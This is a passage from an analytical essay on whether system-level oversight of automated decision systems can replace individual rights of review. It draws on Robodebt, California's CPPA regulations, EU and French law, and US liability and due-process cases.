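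Asked why she had not read the March 2017 ruling, the head of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The volume was a difficulty, although a language model could now sort that many decisions by cause cheaply. But it explains little here, because the branch had listed the ruling in a summary of tribunal cases that reached the department's chief lawyer by 18 May 2017, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

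System-level checks did no better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry into the scheme in January 2017 without waiting for a particular complaint to succeed, and concluded in April that it was operating lawfully. Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. They first withheld this advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed.

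The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

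Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's conclusion to defend the scheme, which made matters worse. An audit that wrongly approves a system can therefore do more harm than one that finds nothing. The bank example leaves out this harm, since the worst its auditors can do is miss the rule.

Appeals eventually had some indirect influence. After the tribunal did not reappoint him, Carney published an article in 2018 arguing that the debts had no legal basis. The article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. In a draft in August 2018, the firm advised that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the method were unlawful. It later repaid A$746 million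 to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The 431 rulings were about one for every 880 people who received a repayment, so appeals alone could not have dealt with Robodebt even if every ruling had led to a full refund. But more than two years before the scheme ended, the appeals had supplied the information that a competent audit needed. The model assumes that an organisation will correct a faulty rule once somebody finds it, but this department had promised the government savings and did not want to know that its method was unlawful.

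The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path for people to seek review of automated decisions, and a body to monitor and audit the systems that make them. To connect the two, it also recommended that departments tell senior officials about significant tribunal rulings and that the new tribunal publish first-tier decisions with wider implications. The Australian Government accepted all of this, at least in principle. Publishing decisions is probably more important than telling senior officials about them, because the department's chief lawyer knew of the March 2017 ruling within about ten weeks, while the people who owed nothing had no way to find out about it.

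## Laws that let one safeguard stand in for the other, and laws that require both

After Robodebt, Australia's Royal Commission recommended both a way for individuals to seek review of decisions and a body to audit automated systems. Laws elsewhere differ on whether an organisation that provides one safeguard must also provide the other. California exempts organisations from an individual right for a few kinds of decision if their automated systems are sound, while several European laws require both safeguards.

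### California's right to opt out

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give people a right to refuse some automated decisions before a company makes them. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

That part covers technology that makes significant decisions, such as whom to hire, without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiters do this for every applicant does not have to offer an opt-out. Similarly, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human takes a meaningful part in the decision.

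In all other cases, section 7221(a) requires the company to let people opt out, unless section 7221(b) makes an exception. The first exception is for a company that lets people appeal to a human with the power to reverse the result. The others cover decisions on hiring, admission to an educational programme, and allocating work or setting pay. They apply only if the company uses the software solely for that purpose, which in hiring and admissions means assessing how well people would perform, and if the software "works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate based upon protected characteristics".

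| What the company does | What the person can demand |
|---|---|
| Lets software decide, and no exception applies | A decision made without the software |
| Lets software decide, but offers an appeal | Reconsideration by a human afterwards |
| Uses software that works and does not discriminate to hire, admit, assign work or set pay | Neither |
| Properly involves a human in every decision | Neither |

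The appeal exception replaces one decision-level safeguard, the opt-out, with another, the right to appeal to a human. The company can let the software decide first and bring in a human only for people who object. An appeal may even suit applicants better than opting out, because the reviewer must consider whatever they submit, whereas the regulations do not guarantee a hearing to people who opt out.

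The exceptions for hiring, admission, work and pay go further, because they let a property of the system replace an individual right. Whether an applicant can opt out depends on how the software treats all the other applicants, which she cannot observe.

In a hypothetical case, an employer's software shortlists 50 people from 5,000 applications. Managers are happy with the people they hire, and the software passes men and women at similar rates. But it misreads the dates on one applicant's CV and credits her with two years of experience instead of twelve. She cannot opt out, and the employer does not have to offer her an appeal. She can ask how the software reached its result, because the exceptions do not cover the right of access in section 7222, and she can ask the employer to correct wrong data. But section 7221 does not require the employer to reconsider her application.

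Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision, which would also replace human review with a guarantee about the system, would require much more than California's regulations, which set no minimum accuracy. An employer could argue that its software works if it cuts 5,000 applications to a manageable number, even if it rejects many of the best candidates. The CPPA could reply that the exception allows the software to be used only to assess how well people would perform, but it would still have no accuracy threshold to enforce.

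The employer is also the first to judge whether its software qualifies. It must tell applicants which exception it relies on. Before using the software, it must also assess the risks to privacy, then review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The regulations mention procedures for making sure the software works, but only as an example of a safeguard that a company may consider. An executive must swear to the CPPA that the company carried out its assessments, and the CPPA sees the assessments only if it asks for them.

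One provision does connect individual complaints to control of the system. If many people complain about risks to their privacy, that can count as a material change, which requires the company to update its assessment. But people with no right to appeal have fewer occasions to complain.

### How the evaluation exception lost its evaluation

The CPPA's early drafts would have made employers do more to qualify for the exception. According to the CPPA's *Fact Sheet* on its draft of March 2024, an employer could rely on an "evaluation exception" only if it had checked that the software worked as intended and did not discriminate, and had safeguards to keep it that way. The CPPA's formal proposal of November 2024 would have let companies use a developer's evaluation if they reviewed it and added their own safeguards for accuracy and non-discrimination. In May 2025 the CPPA replaced these requirements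 with what it calls a "performance-based standard" and removed the duty to evaluate from the exception.

The same revision reduced the number of decisions that needed an exception. The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (October 2024) covered software that "substantially facilitate[d]" a human's decision, for instance by supplying a key factor. The final text covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces the human.

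The new standard is stricter in one respect. Under the earlier drafts, an employer that tested its software carefully but overlooked a bias might have kept the exception because it had done the evaluation. Under the final text, it loses the exception because the software discriminates unlawfully. Even so, the earlier drafts would probably have protected applicants better. Anyone can establish that an evaluation is missing, but proving that software discriminates usually takes data on many people. An employer that never tests its software also has less evidence that anyone could use against it.

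### Objections from both sides

Appendix B to the CPPA's final statement of reasons (*FSOR Appendix B*) summarises the comments on the May 2025 draft and the agency's replies without naming the commenters.

One critic warned that an employer could now "simply pronounce" that it met the conditions. The CPPA replied that a business must actually comply. That is legally correct, but it does not explain how anyone would find out if a business had not complied. Another commenter wanted people to keep the opt-out even when a company offers an appeal. The CPPA declined because it wanted to balance privacy with flexibility for businesses, but it promised to monitor the market.

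Other critics objected that the narrower definition of the technology would let a company avoid the rules by adding a token human reviewer, as they thought businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring software. They also argued that people rely too heavily on automated systems. One proposal would have required reviewers to have enough time and resources as well as authority. The CPPA answered that a reviewer who must analyse the output already has to spend the necessary time on it. Under that reading, review by a recruiter who approves hundreds of rejections an hour would not be enough, but the reading appears only in a reply to a comment, so a court might not follow it.

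Businesses mostly objected that the right went too far. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in February 2025 that the draft created opt-out rights the statute does not contain, and that any opt-out should cover only decisions made without human involvement. The CPPA maintained that the statute required it to regulate opt-outs, but its May revision made roughly the change CalChamber wanted.

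A commenter on that revision still thought it was unclear how a company would know that its software "works", and suggested requiring only reasonable steps to verify it. The CPPA kept its wording, saying that a flexible standard suits many industries. The suggestion would have softened the standard but also brought back something close to a duty to test.

The CPPA said it made an exception for hiring because an opt-out may not be feasible there, for example when people apply for work that starts the same day. It refused to extend the exception to dismissals, because a company is unlikely to make so many in one day that opt-outs become unworkable. Its argument was about practicality, and it did not claim that good software removes the need for a human. The exception is also broader than this argument justifies, since an employer that takes six weeks to fill a post has time to hear an appeal.

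### "Suitable measures" under Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR

Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR also lets EU or national law authorise solely automated decisions, provided that law lays down "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention only for decisions that rely on contract or consent. Read literally, the GDPR might therefore let a parliament authorise automated benefit decisions and choose testing and trained overseers as the suitable measures, with no individual review.

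The Court of Justice closed most of that gap in *SCHUFA*. It used one of the GDPR's recitals to interpret the vague word "suitable", and explained that such a law must require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The law must also give people at least the chance to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. On this reading, a legislature that relies on Article 22(2)(b) must provide both safeguards.

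### Finland's conditions for automated decisions

Finland had already done so in a public administration law that took effect on 1 May 2023. The Swedish text, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlex, 2023), adds a chapter on automated decisions to the country's Administrative Procedure Act.

Under section 53e, an authority may let software decide a case only if no part of it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The software must apply rules that the authority worked out beforehand from the law. Section 53f adds that the person must be able to have the authority reconsider the whole decision free of charge, unless the decision grants what they asked for and doesn't concern anyone else. The authority may not automate the reconsideration. It must also tell people that software decided their case.

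A separate Finnish act on information management sets the system-level conditions, and the KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) shows how one authority applied them. The centre, an agency that works with Finland's employment services, decided in October 2024 to automate employment statements, on which other bodies base decisions about unemployment benefit. Before starting, it had to document its rules, test the procedure, appoint people to monitor its quality and plan how to correct errors. It also had to publish its decision to introduce the software. For at least five years after closing a case, it must be able to show which rules the software applied and where an official took part.

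A Californian employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it either offers an appeal or uses hiring software that works. Finland requires both kinds of safeguard, so an authority may automate a decision only if it controls the software and a human will reconsider the result on request.

Finnish law also keeps many difficult cases away from software. If a jobseeker left her last job because of her health, an official might have to judge whether her reason was good enough, and the software could then complete the statement. The KEHA Centre uses only fixed rules, and Traficom, the transport agency, does not use machine learning for automated decisions. The Finnish duties therefore cover fixed-rule programs, which fall outside the EU's AI Act, but the experience of these two agencies does not show how well the duties would work for machine-learning systems.

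The arrangement has weak points. A jobseeker cannot appeal directly against an employment statement, but has to ask the employment authority to reconsider it or appeal against the benefit decision that follows from it. Nobody can appeal against the KEHA Centre's decision to introduce the software, so a fault in the software's rules can be found only through individual cases or the centre's own checks. And because the authority may base those rules on its settled practice, an official who reconsiders a case might repeat the software's mistake.

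Finnish Customs has had more freedom since January 2024. When a request for review contains a new claim or new evidence, its software may approve the claim, but a customs official must issue any other decision. This division resembles the European Commission's 1992 suggestion for bank loans. It saves officials' time on easy cases while ensuring that a human decides any refusal.

### The French Constitutional Council's decision of 2018

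France's Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, reached a similar combination in a different way. A group of senators challenged a law that let public authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that officials would stop judging people's circumstances, and that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules until the authority no longer knew the rules behind its decisions.

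In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Council upheld the law because it attached three conditions to such decisions:

- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and explain the main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
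- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The first condition requires a French authority that wants to keep its algorithm secret to involve a human in the decision. This is stricter than the rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which a court or regulator weighs a company's trade secrets against the customer's interests.

The Council also set a condition for the system as a whole, requiring an authority to control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to each person in detail and in an intelligible form how the algorithm handled their case. The Council inferred that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules unless it controls and validates the changes.

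The bill originally required control without giving a purpose. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) added the words about explaining the process to the person concerned. A French authority can no longer meet the duty through technical monitoring alone unless the monitoring helps it explain individual decisions. The system-level duty exists partly to make the individual right possible, and Kaminski and Malgieri hoped impact assessments would serve a similar purpose.

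The strictest of these conditions apply only when an algorithm decides alone, so an authority that exaggerates its officials' part in a decision can avoid the ban on deciding appeals solely by algorithm. The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's rights ombudsman, questioned both how much humans contribute to decisions that authorities call "partially automated" and the explanations people get. Some complaints it received suggested systemic problems, especially with Affelnet, an online procedure for allocating school places.

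### Passenger data: fixed criteria and a human check

When software can bring someone under police suspicion, EU law requires both safeguards, even if the person doesn't ask for them. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but limited the powers it grants to what is strictly necessary, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (CJEU, 2022).

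Some of the limits concern the system. IEU Monitoring reports that the databases must be non-discriminatory, and that the unit may not use self-learning AI that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. The French Council had set nearly the same limit four years earlier.

Other requirements concern the individual passenger. The directive already required a human to review every match, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court added that states must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for checking a match, and that the person affected must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

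Good matching criteria would not have been enough because the software made so many errors. According to the judgment, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six passenger matches it produced in 2018 and 2019.

Few of those passengers would have known to ask for a review, so automatic review protected them far better than a right like the one in Article 22(3) would have. The criteria for reviewers may also reduce the conflict between consistency and individual judgement, because two officials reviewing the same match should ask the same questions. But reviewing every case is expensive, and the expense is easier to justify when people could otherwise face a police investigation than when they could be refused an overdraft.

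### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies both safeguards to companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Article 10 regulates oversight of the systems. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through it, with workers' representatives involved. The platform must have enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and it may not dismiss or punish them for doing their job. If the overseers find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it.

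Article 10 also governs individual decisions by allowing only a human to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account. Uber would have broken this rule if it deactivated drivers in the way the Dutch authority found.

Article 11 gives individuals the right to an explanation and a review of decisions that software made or supported, so a platform cannot avoid these obligations by involving a human in the decision. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions, which may include changing the system.

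That last duty fills a gap in the laws of Colorado and the UK, neither of which expressly requires a company that loses ten reviews to look for a common cause. Under Article 11, a single successful challenge obliges the platform to deal with the cause. In the earlier bank example, this link could turn the two safeguards from substitutes into complements. But the article does not expressly require the platform to reopen the cases of other workers affected by the same fault.

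Few workers may be able to use these rights yet. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but in August *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft act whose main provisions were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps.

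Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, was still asking the government to present a bill, so Germany has almost certainly missed the deadline. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a driver in a country without a national law implementing it cannot normally rely on Article 11 against a platform in court, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Article 22 of the GDPR applies directly, so for now it remains the safer basis for a claim.

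### Consumer credit since November 2026

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a stronger individual right than the GDPR does. Its Article 18, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing, give her own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and its decision.

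OQ's dispute was largely about whether her score or the lender's refusal was the automated decision. Under Article 18 this would not have mattered, because her assessment clearly involved automated processing. A lender also cannot avoid Article 18 by showing that its scoring system is accurate and well supervised. But the article sets no test for when a refusal is wrong, so a lender can review an application and refuse it again.

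The article also requires lenders to establish and document their procedures for assessing creditworthiness, which should give a reviewer something to check a decision against. The AI Act will add fuller system-level duties in December 2027. Until then, a refused applicant will be able to demand a human review from a bank, but the bank will not have to appoint overseers.

### What the replacement clauses have in common

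Among these laws, only California's exceptions for hiring, admission, work and pay and Colorado's clause for insurers let control of a system remove an individual right. Each covers a limited set of decisions, and both seem to have practical motives. The CPPA thought opt-outs might not be feasible in hiring, and Colorado presumably wanted to spare insurers a second set of rules. Neither provision depends on evidence that people lose nothing without the right.

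Both also test a system largely for unlawful discrimination. That protects people whom software treats worse because of their race or sex, but not someone it misjudges for another reason, such as an employment history it cannot interpret. California also requires the software to work, but software that works for the business can still fail a particular applicant. Colorado's clause requires less, because an insurer qualifies by being subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms, whether or not its own algorithm works well.

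The European laws differ most clearly from California's in what someone can do about a mistake they can point to. A Finnish jobseeker, a French citizen appealing against an algorithm's decision and a borrower refused a loan can each make an organisation look at their case again, however well its system performs on average, but the Californian applicant whose dates the software misread cannot.

The clauses may also make the system itself harder to correct. If the Californian employer's software wrongly rejected 200 of its 5,000 applicants, and a tenth of those 200 appealed with a 60% chance of success, appeals would reverse only 12 rejections. But if several of those 12 files contained misread dates, the employer would have good reason to check how the software reads dates and to review the other 188 rejections. Access requests could supply some of the same information, since an applicant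 who sees how the software scored her may notice the error and report it. Even then, section 7221 would not require the employer to reconsider anyone.

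## Conditions under which one regime could replace the other

California's exceptions take an individual right away from some job applicants without any evidence that good software makes up for the loss. Economists and American courts have faced similar choices about accidents, welfare benefits and medical products, and their answers suggest what that evidence would have to show.

### Safety rules and lawsuits

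Economists compare two ways of making companies careful. Safety regulation requires precautions in advance, while liability lets injured people sue afterwards. Regulation resembles system-level oversight because it applies whether or not anyone complains, and liability resembles a decision-level safeguard because it starts with one person's injury.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which works better. They are whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it does, whether injured people would sue, and what each method costs to run. A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the first three into mathematics. A company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident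 that does harm h. The best x for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

A company that worries only about lawsuits will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that the victim sues and y is what the company owns. If only one applicant in ten would sue over a wrongful refusal that cost her €1,000, a bank has no financial reason to spend more than €100 on preventing it.

Regulation requires companies to take precautions even if nobody sues. But Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell risky companies from safe ones, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

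Suppose two lenders test their software, and a lender that spends x thousand euros on testing reduces its chance of a serious fault to 1/(1 + x). A fault would do €100,000 of harm at one lender and €900,000 at the other. The table gives the two lenders' combined testing costs and expected harm, in thousands of euros, assuming the regulator chooses the best single standard.

| Chance that victims sue | Regulation alone | Liability alone | Both |
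|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.4 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 50% | 87.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| 10% | 87.4 | 137.1 | 87.4 |

If everyone sues, liability alone is enough, because each lender knows its own risk and tests accordingly. If 50% sue, combining liability with the rule works best. The rule makes the safer lender spend €9,000, and the fear of lawsuits makes the riskier one spend about €20,200. If only 10% sue, lawsuits are too rare to add anything to the rule. Shavell proves that the same pattern holds generally in the model.

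People appealed against about one in ten of the Medicare Advantage refusals described earlier, so the bottom row is probably the most relevant to automated decisions. In that row, system-level duties are the better choice if the only aim is to make organisations careful.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason for combining liability with regulation that applies even if every victim sues. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, and it may not know in advance how much care the court will expect. The working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), explains that the company's response depends on how uncertain it is. If it is slightly uncertain, it will take more care than necessary, because a little extra spending makes it much less likely to lose in court. If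 it is very uncertain, extra spending hardly changes its chances, so it may take too little care.

A minimum safety rule helps when a company would otherwise take too little care, but makes matters worse when it would already take too much. Combining the rule with liability is therefore better than liability alone only under certain conditions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add that the argument needs another mild assumption. Where the combination helps, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the rule should usually require less care than would be ideal, because the threat of liability induces the rest.

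In Colorado, a bank can't yet know when a court will consider human review "commercially reasonable". If the bank responds by doing very little, a minimum duty to test its software would probably help. Kolstad and colleagues would use regulation alone where lawsuits have no chance of success, for example because the harm is spread across many people who each lose too little to notice.

Uncertainty can also be an argument for replacement. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the premise that courts make mistakes and that this risk discourages companies from doing useful things. They conclude that complying with a safety standard should sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

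### Where the analogy with accidents fails

Review gives a bank a weaker incentive to avoid wrongly refusing loans than liability would, unless a fine or a claim for compensation follows. A company that loses a lawsuit has to pay for the harm, but a bank that reverses a refusal after review usually only has to spend the reviewer's time and make a loan it should have made anyway.

Both models also overstate how well regulation works, because they assume that companies obey the safety rule and that the rule specifies how much care to take. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no error rate, and a bank could appoint an overseer who finds no errors.

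Individual review is also more valuable than the models suggest, because applicants may have information that the company lacks. In Shavell's model, the company knows its own risk best and the victim's only role is to sue. But an applicant refused by a bank may be the only person who knows that a debt on her file belongs to someone else. Her complaint gives the bank that information as well as a reason to be careful.

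Finally, the models include only the costs of harm and precaution. They assign no value to a hearing or an explanation, so they can't be used to answer Kaminski's argument that individual rights have purposes besides accuracy.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the price of a hearing

In constitutional cases, American courts weigh an extra individual procedure against its cost more directly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, but the payments stopped. He argued that the government owed him a hearing before stopping them, as it owed welfare recipients after *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

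The Court rejected his claim by six votes to two. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra or different safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would require

On the first factor, the Court thought disabled workers would usually need the money less than welfare recipients, because disability benefits were not reserved for the poor. Anyone who won later would also receive back pay. On the second, it thought a hearing would add little because most cases depended on written medical reports. It said procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". On the third, it expected many people to demand hearings if their benefits continued in the meantime, and warned that the cost might come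 out of other claimants' benefits.

The parties disagreed about the error rate. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of challenges succeeded at the hearing stage. The rate was 3.3% if one counted all terminations and left out mistakes that the agency corrected at an earlier stage. The Court did not treat either figure as decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

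The test can be simplified to an inequality, although the Court did not reduce it to money. An extra safeguard is worth having if

(errors it would correct × harm from each error) > cost of the safeguard

The value of individual review therefore depends on how good the system already is. In the earlier bank example, appeals corrected 80 wrongful refusals when there was no audit, but only 24 when an audit had already dealt with the faulty rule. If each wrongful refusal did €1,000 of harm and the appeals process cost €50,000, the appeals process would be worth having without the audit but not with it.

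*Mathews v. Eldridge* doesn't support abolishing individual review. Eldridge had already seen the agency's reasons and had a chance to reply, and he could still have a full hearing after his disability payments stopped. The Supreme Court was deciding when the hearing should happen and what form it should take, and it repeated that the government must give a person some form of hearing before finally taking away a property interest. The constitutional rule binds only governments, so it would not give a bank's customers a hearing.

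Back pay could not undo the hardship Eldridge's family suffered after his benefits stopped. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that they faced foreclosure on their home, lost their furniture and had to sleep in one bed. The government conceded that people waited 10 to 11 months for a decision after requesting a hearing, and the Court said the full delay, from the cutoff of benefits to the decision, was more than a year.

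### Why a catheter's approval blocked a lawsuit and a drug's did not

In US product law, system-level control has sometimes replaced individual claims. In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a balloon catheter above the pressure limit on its label, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery and sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law, arguing that it had designed, labelled and made the catheter badly.

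The Supreme Court ruled against Riegel in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by eight votes to one according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Under a 1976 federal statute, states cannot impose medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. According to the opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, the Food and Drug Administration had approved this particular catheter. Such approvals took an average of 1,200 hours of review, and Medtronic needed permission to change the design or label in ways that affected safety. A New York jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have imposed a different requirement.

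The Court had earlier allowed lawsuits over devices cleared by a quicker route for products equivalent to existing ones. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by that route and fully approved only 32, so the review that replaced lawsuits was unusually thorough.

The Court also doubted that juries would set better standards than the FDA, because a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that the ruling left people without compensation if an approved device turned out to be unsafe. The majority still allowed claims that a manufacturer had broken the FDA's rules.

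A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of the drug Phenergan, and a Vermont jury found that Wyeth's warning about injecting it into a vein was inadequate. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label blocked her claim, but the Court disagreed. The manufacturer remained responsible for its label at all times. According to the official summary of the case, Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own, and there was no evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

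The results differed because Congress had written a clause displacing state requirements for devices but not for drugs, and because Wyeth could have satisfied both the FDA and the jury. The difference doesn't reflect a better review of devices. Ginsburg had pointed out in *Riegel* that the FDA examines new drugs at least as rigorously. The trade article *Wyeth v. Levine* notes that the Court left open whether approval might block a claim on other facts.

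On both points, the AI Act looks more like the law on drugs. It expressly leaves the GDPR in force, and a bank can reconsider one refusal without breaching any duty to supervise its software. For credit scoring, the Act also requires nothing equivalent to the FDA's 1,200 hours of review, because Article 43 lets the provider assess its own compliance. A legislature that wanted oversight to displace individual claims would need to say so, and should probably require much more thorough oversight first.

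### Six conditions

The following conditions are an inference from these three bodies of work and the evidence on automated decisions. No statute or court has adopted them. System-level oversight could fully replace a decision-level safeguard if:

- **The same people are covered.** A duty to supervise machine-learning systems does nothing for somebody refused by a program with fixed rules.
- **The aim is accuracy alone.** If people are also entitled to a hearing or to reasons, finding more errors won't provide them.
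- **Overseers can measure errors, and most errors share a cause.** Otherwise an audit will miss people whose files contain unusual mistakes.
- **The organisation reopens past cases.** Correcting the software helps only later applicants.
- **The harm is reversible or the organisation compensates people for it.** *Mathews* relied on back pay, and Ginsburg's objection in *Riegel* was that nothing similar existed. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also finds that using both methods may be best when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury.
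- **Someone affected can enforce the duty.** Even after *Riegel*, patients can sue a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's rules. Without such a right, people depend on the organisation or a regulator choosing to act.

A legislature could write coverage, reopening and enforcement into almost any statute. The other three conditions depend mainly on the decision itself. If one of those three is only slightly unmet, a legislature might still drop individual review because its remaining benefit would not justify its cost. That would be a policy choice to accept some loss, since the safeguards would not be equivalent.

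### Four decisions

The table applies the three conditions that depend on the decision. It assumes that the law already provides for coverage, reopening and enforcement, which favors system-level oversight.

| Decision | Is accuracy the only aim? | Can overseers measure errors, and do most share a cause? | Is the harm reversible or compensable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-camera fine | Yes, for the speed reading | Yes, for the speed reading | Usually, by a refund |
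| Credit refusal | Partly | Only partly | Sometimes |
| Welfare fraud flag that stops payments | No | Only partly | Often not |
| Exam grade estimated by a formula | No | Shared cause, but no true grade to check | Only for a short time |

Speed cameras are the closest case to one where system-level oversight could replace an individual right. If a camera reads 8 km/h too high, it does so for every driver, and a technician can discover this by testing it against a known speed. The authority could then cancel every affected fine since the last successful test. A driver who contested the reading would rarely have better evidence than the test. Regular testing and automatic refunds could therefore replace the right to contest the speed reading, provided drivers could see the test results and enforce the refunds. They could not replace the right to argue that someone else was driving or that there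 was an emergency.

Credit refusals are harder because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of them to find out, but this would be expensive and still wouldn't show whose file contained someone else's debt. Refusing a mortgage can also do more harm than refusing a small overdraft, because the applicant may lose the house they were trying to buy, whereas an overdraft applicant can apply elsewhere the same day. The case for dropping individual review is therefore better for overdrafts than for mortgages, though neither meets all the conditions.

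System-level oversight is a very poor replacement for individual rights when a welfare fraud flag stops payments. The flag accuses a particular person of dishonesty, and an audit can't establish what each claimant intended. Most of Michigan's reversed fraud findings were wrong about intent. Stopping payments by mistake can also leave people without food or rent before anyone corrects the error. If the flag only tells an investigator to look at a file, and payments continue, the claimant may not need a separate right to contest the flag. But the investigator must still hear the claimant before finding fraud.

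Whether system-level oversight could replace individual rights over exam grades depends on how the software produces the grades. When a formula estimated grades in 2020, the students had not taken the exam, so there was no true result to compare with the estimate. A student could also object to being judged by her school's past results, even if the estimates were accurate on average. By the time an audit found a fault, universities might have filled their places.

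If a machine marks multiple-choice papers with a wrong answer key, the exam board can correct the key and re-mark every paper within hours. This would be better than waiting for appeals, and it would avoid Huq's problem that wealthier families appeal more often. Individual review would then matter only for rare mistakes, such as a smudged answer sheet.

### What individual review would need to replace oversight

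In Shavell's model, liability can replace regulation if every victim sues and the company can pay for all the harm. Similarly, individual review could replace system-level oversight only if nearly everyone the software wronged got a review and the organisation bore the cost of its mistakes.

The audit in the bank example corrected 700 of 1,000 wrongful refusals. If 80% of justified appeals succeeded, appeals would match that number only if 87.5% of the wrongly refused applicants appealed. No appeals process described here comes near that rate, so the bank would have to review all 10,000 refusals without waiting for appeals. These include 9,000 correct refusals, some of which reviewers might reverse by mistake.

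The reviewers would also need authority to question the bank's rules, or they would uphold every refusal that a bad rule had caused. If they found a fault that affected other cases, the bank would have to correct it and reopen those cases. A right with both features would go further than the Platform Work Directive. It would in effect be a system-level duty that one person's complaint triggers.

Some errors would still never reach a reviewer. Students don't appeal against grades that are too high, and people can't contest a job advertisement that software never showed them. Review also comes too late where a wrong match could lead to an arrest, so somebody must be able to stop the system before it harms more people.

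Individual review is most likely to be able to replace statistical monitoring where an organisation makes very few decisions. A charity that uses software to refuse three housing applicants a year can't learn much from its refusal rate, but one person could carefully review all three files. If a hundred such charities use the same software, though, they refuse 300 people between them, and a fault that looks like bad luck at each charity might be obvious to the software's provider.
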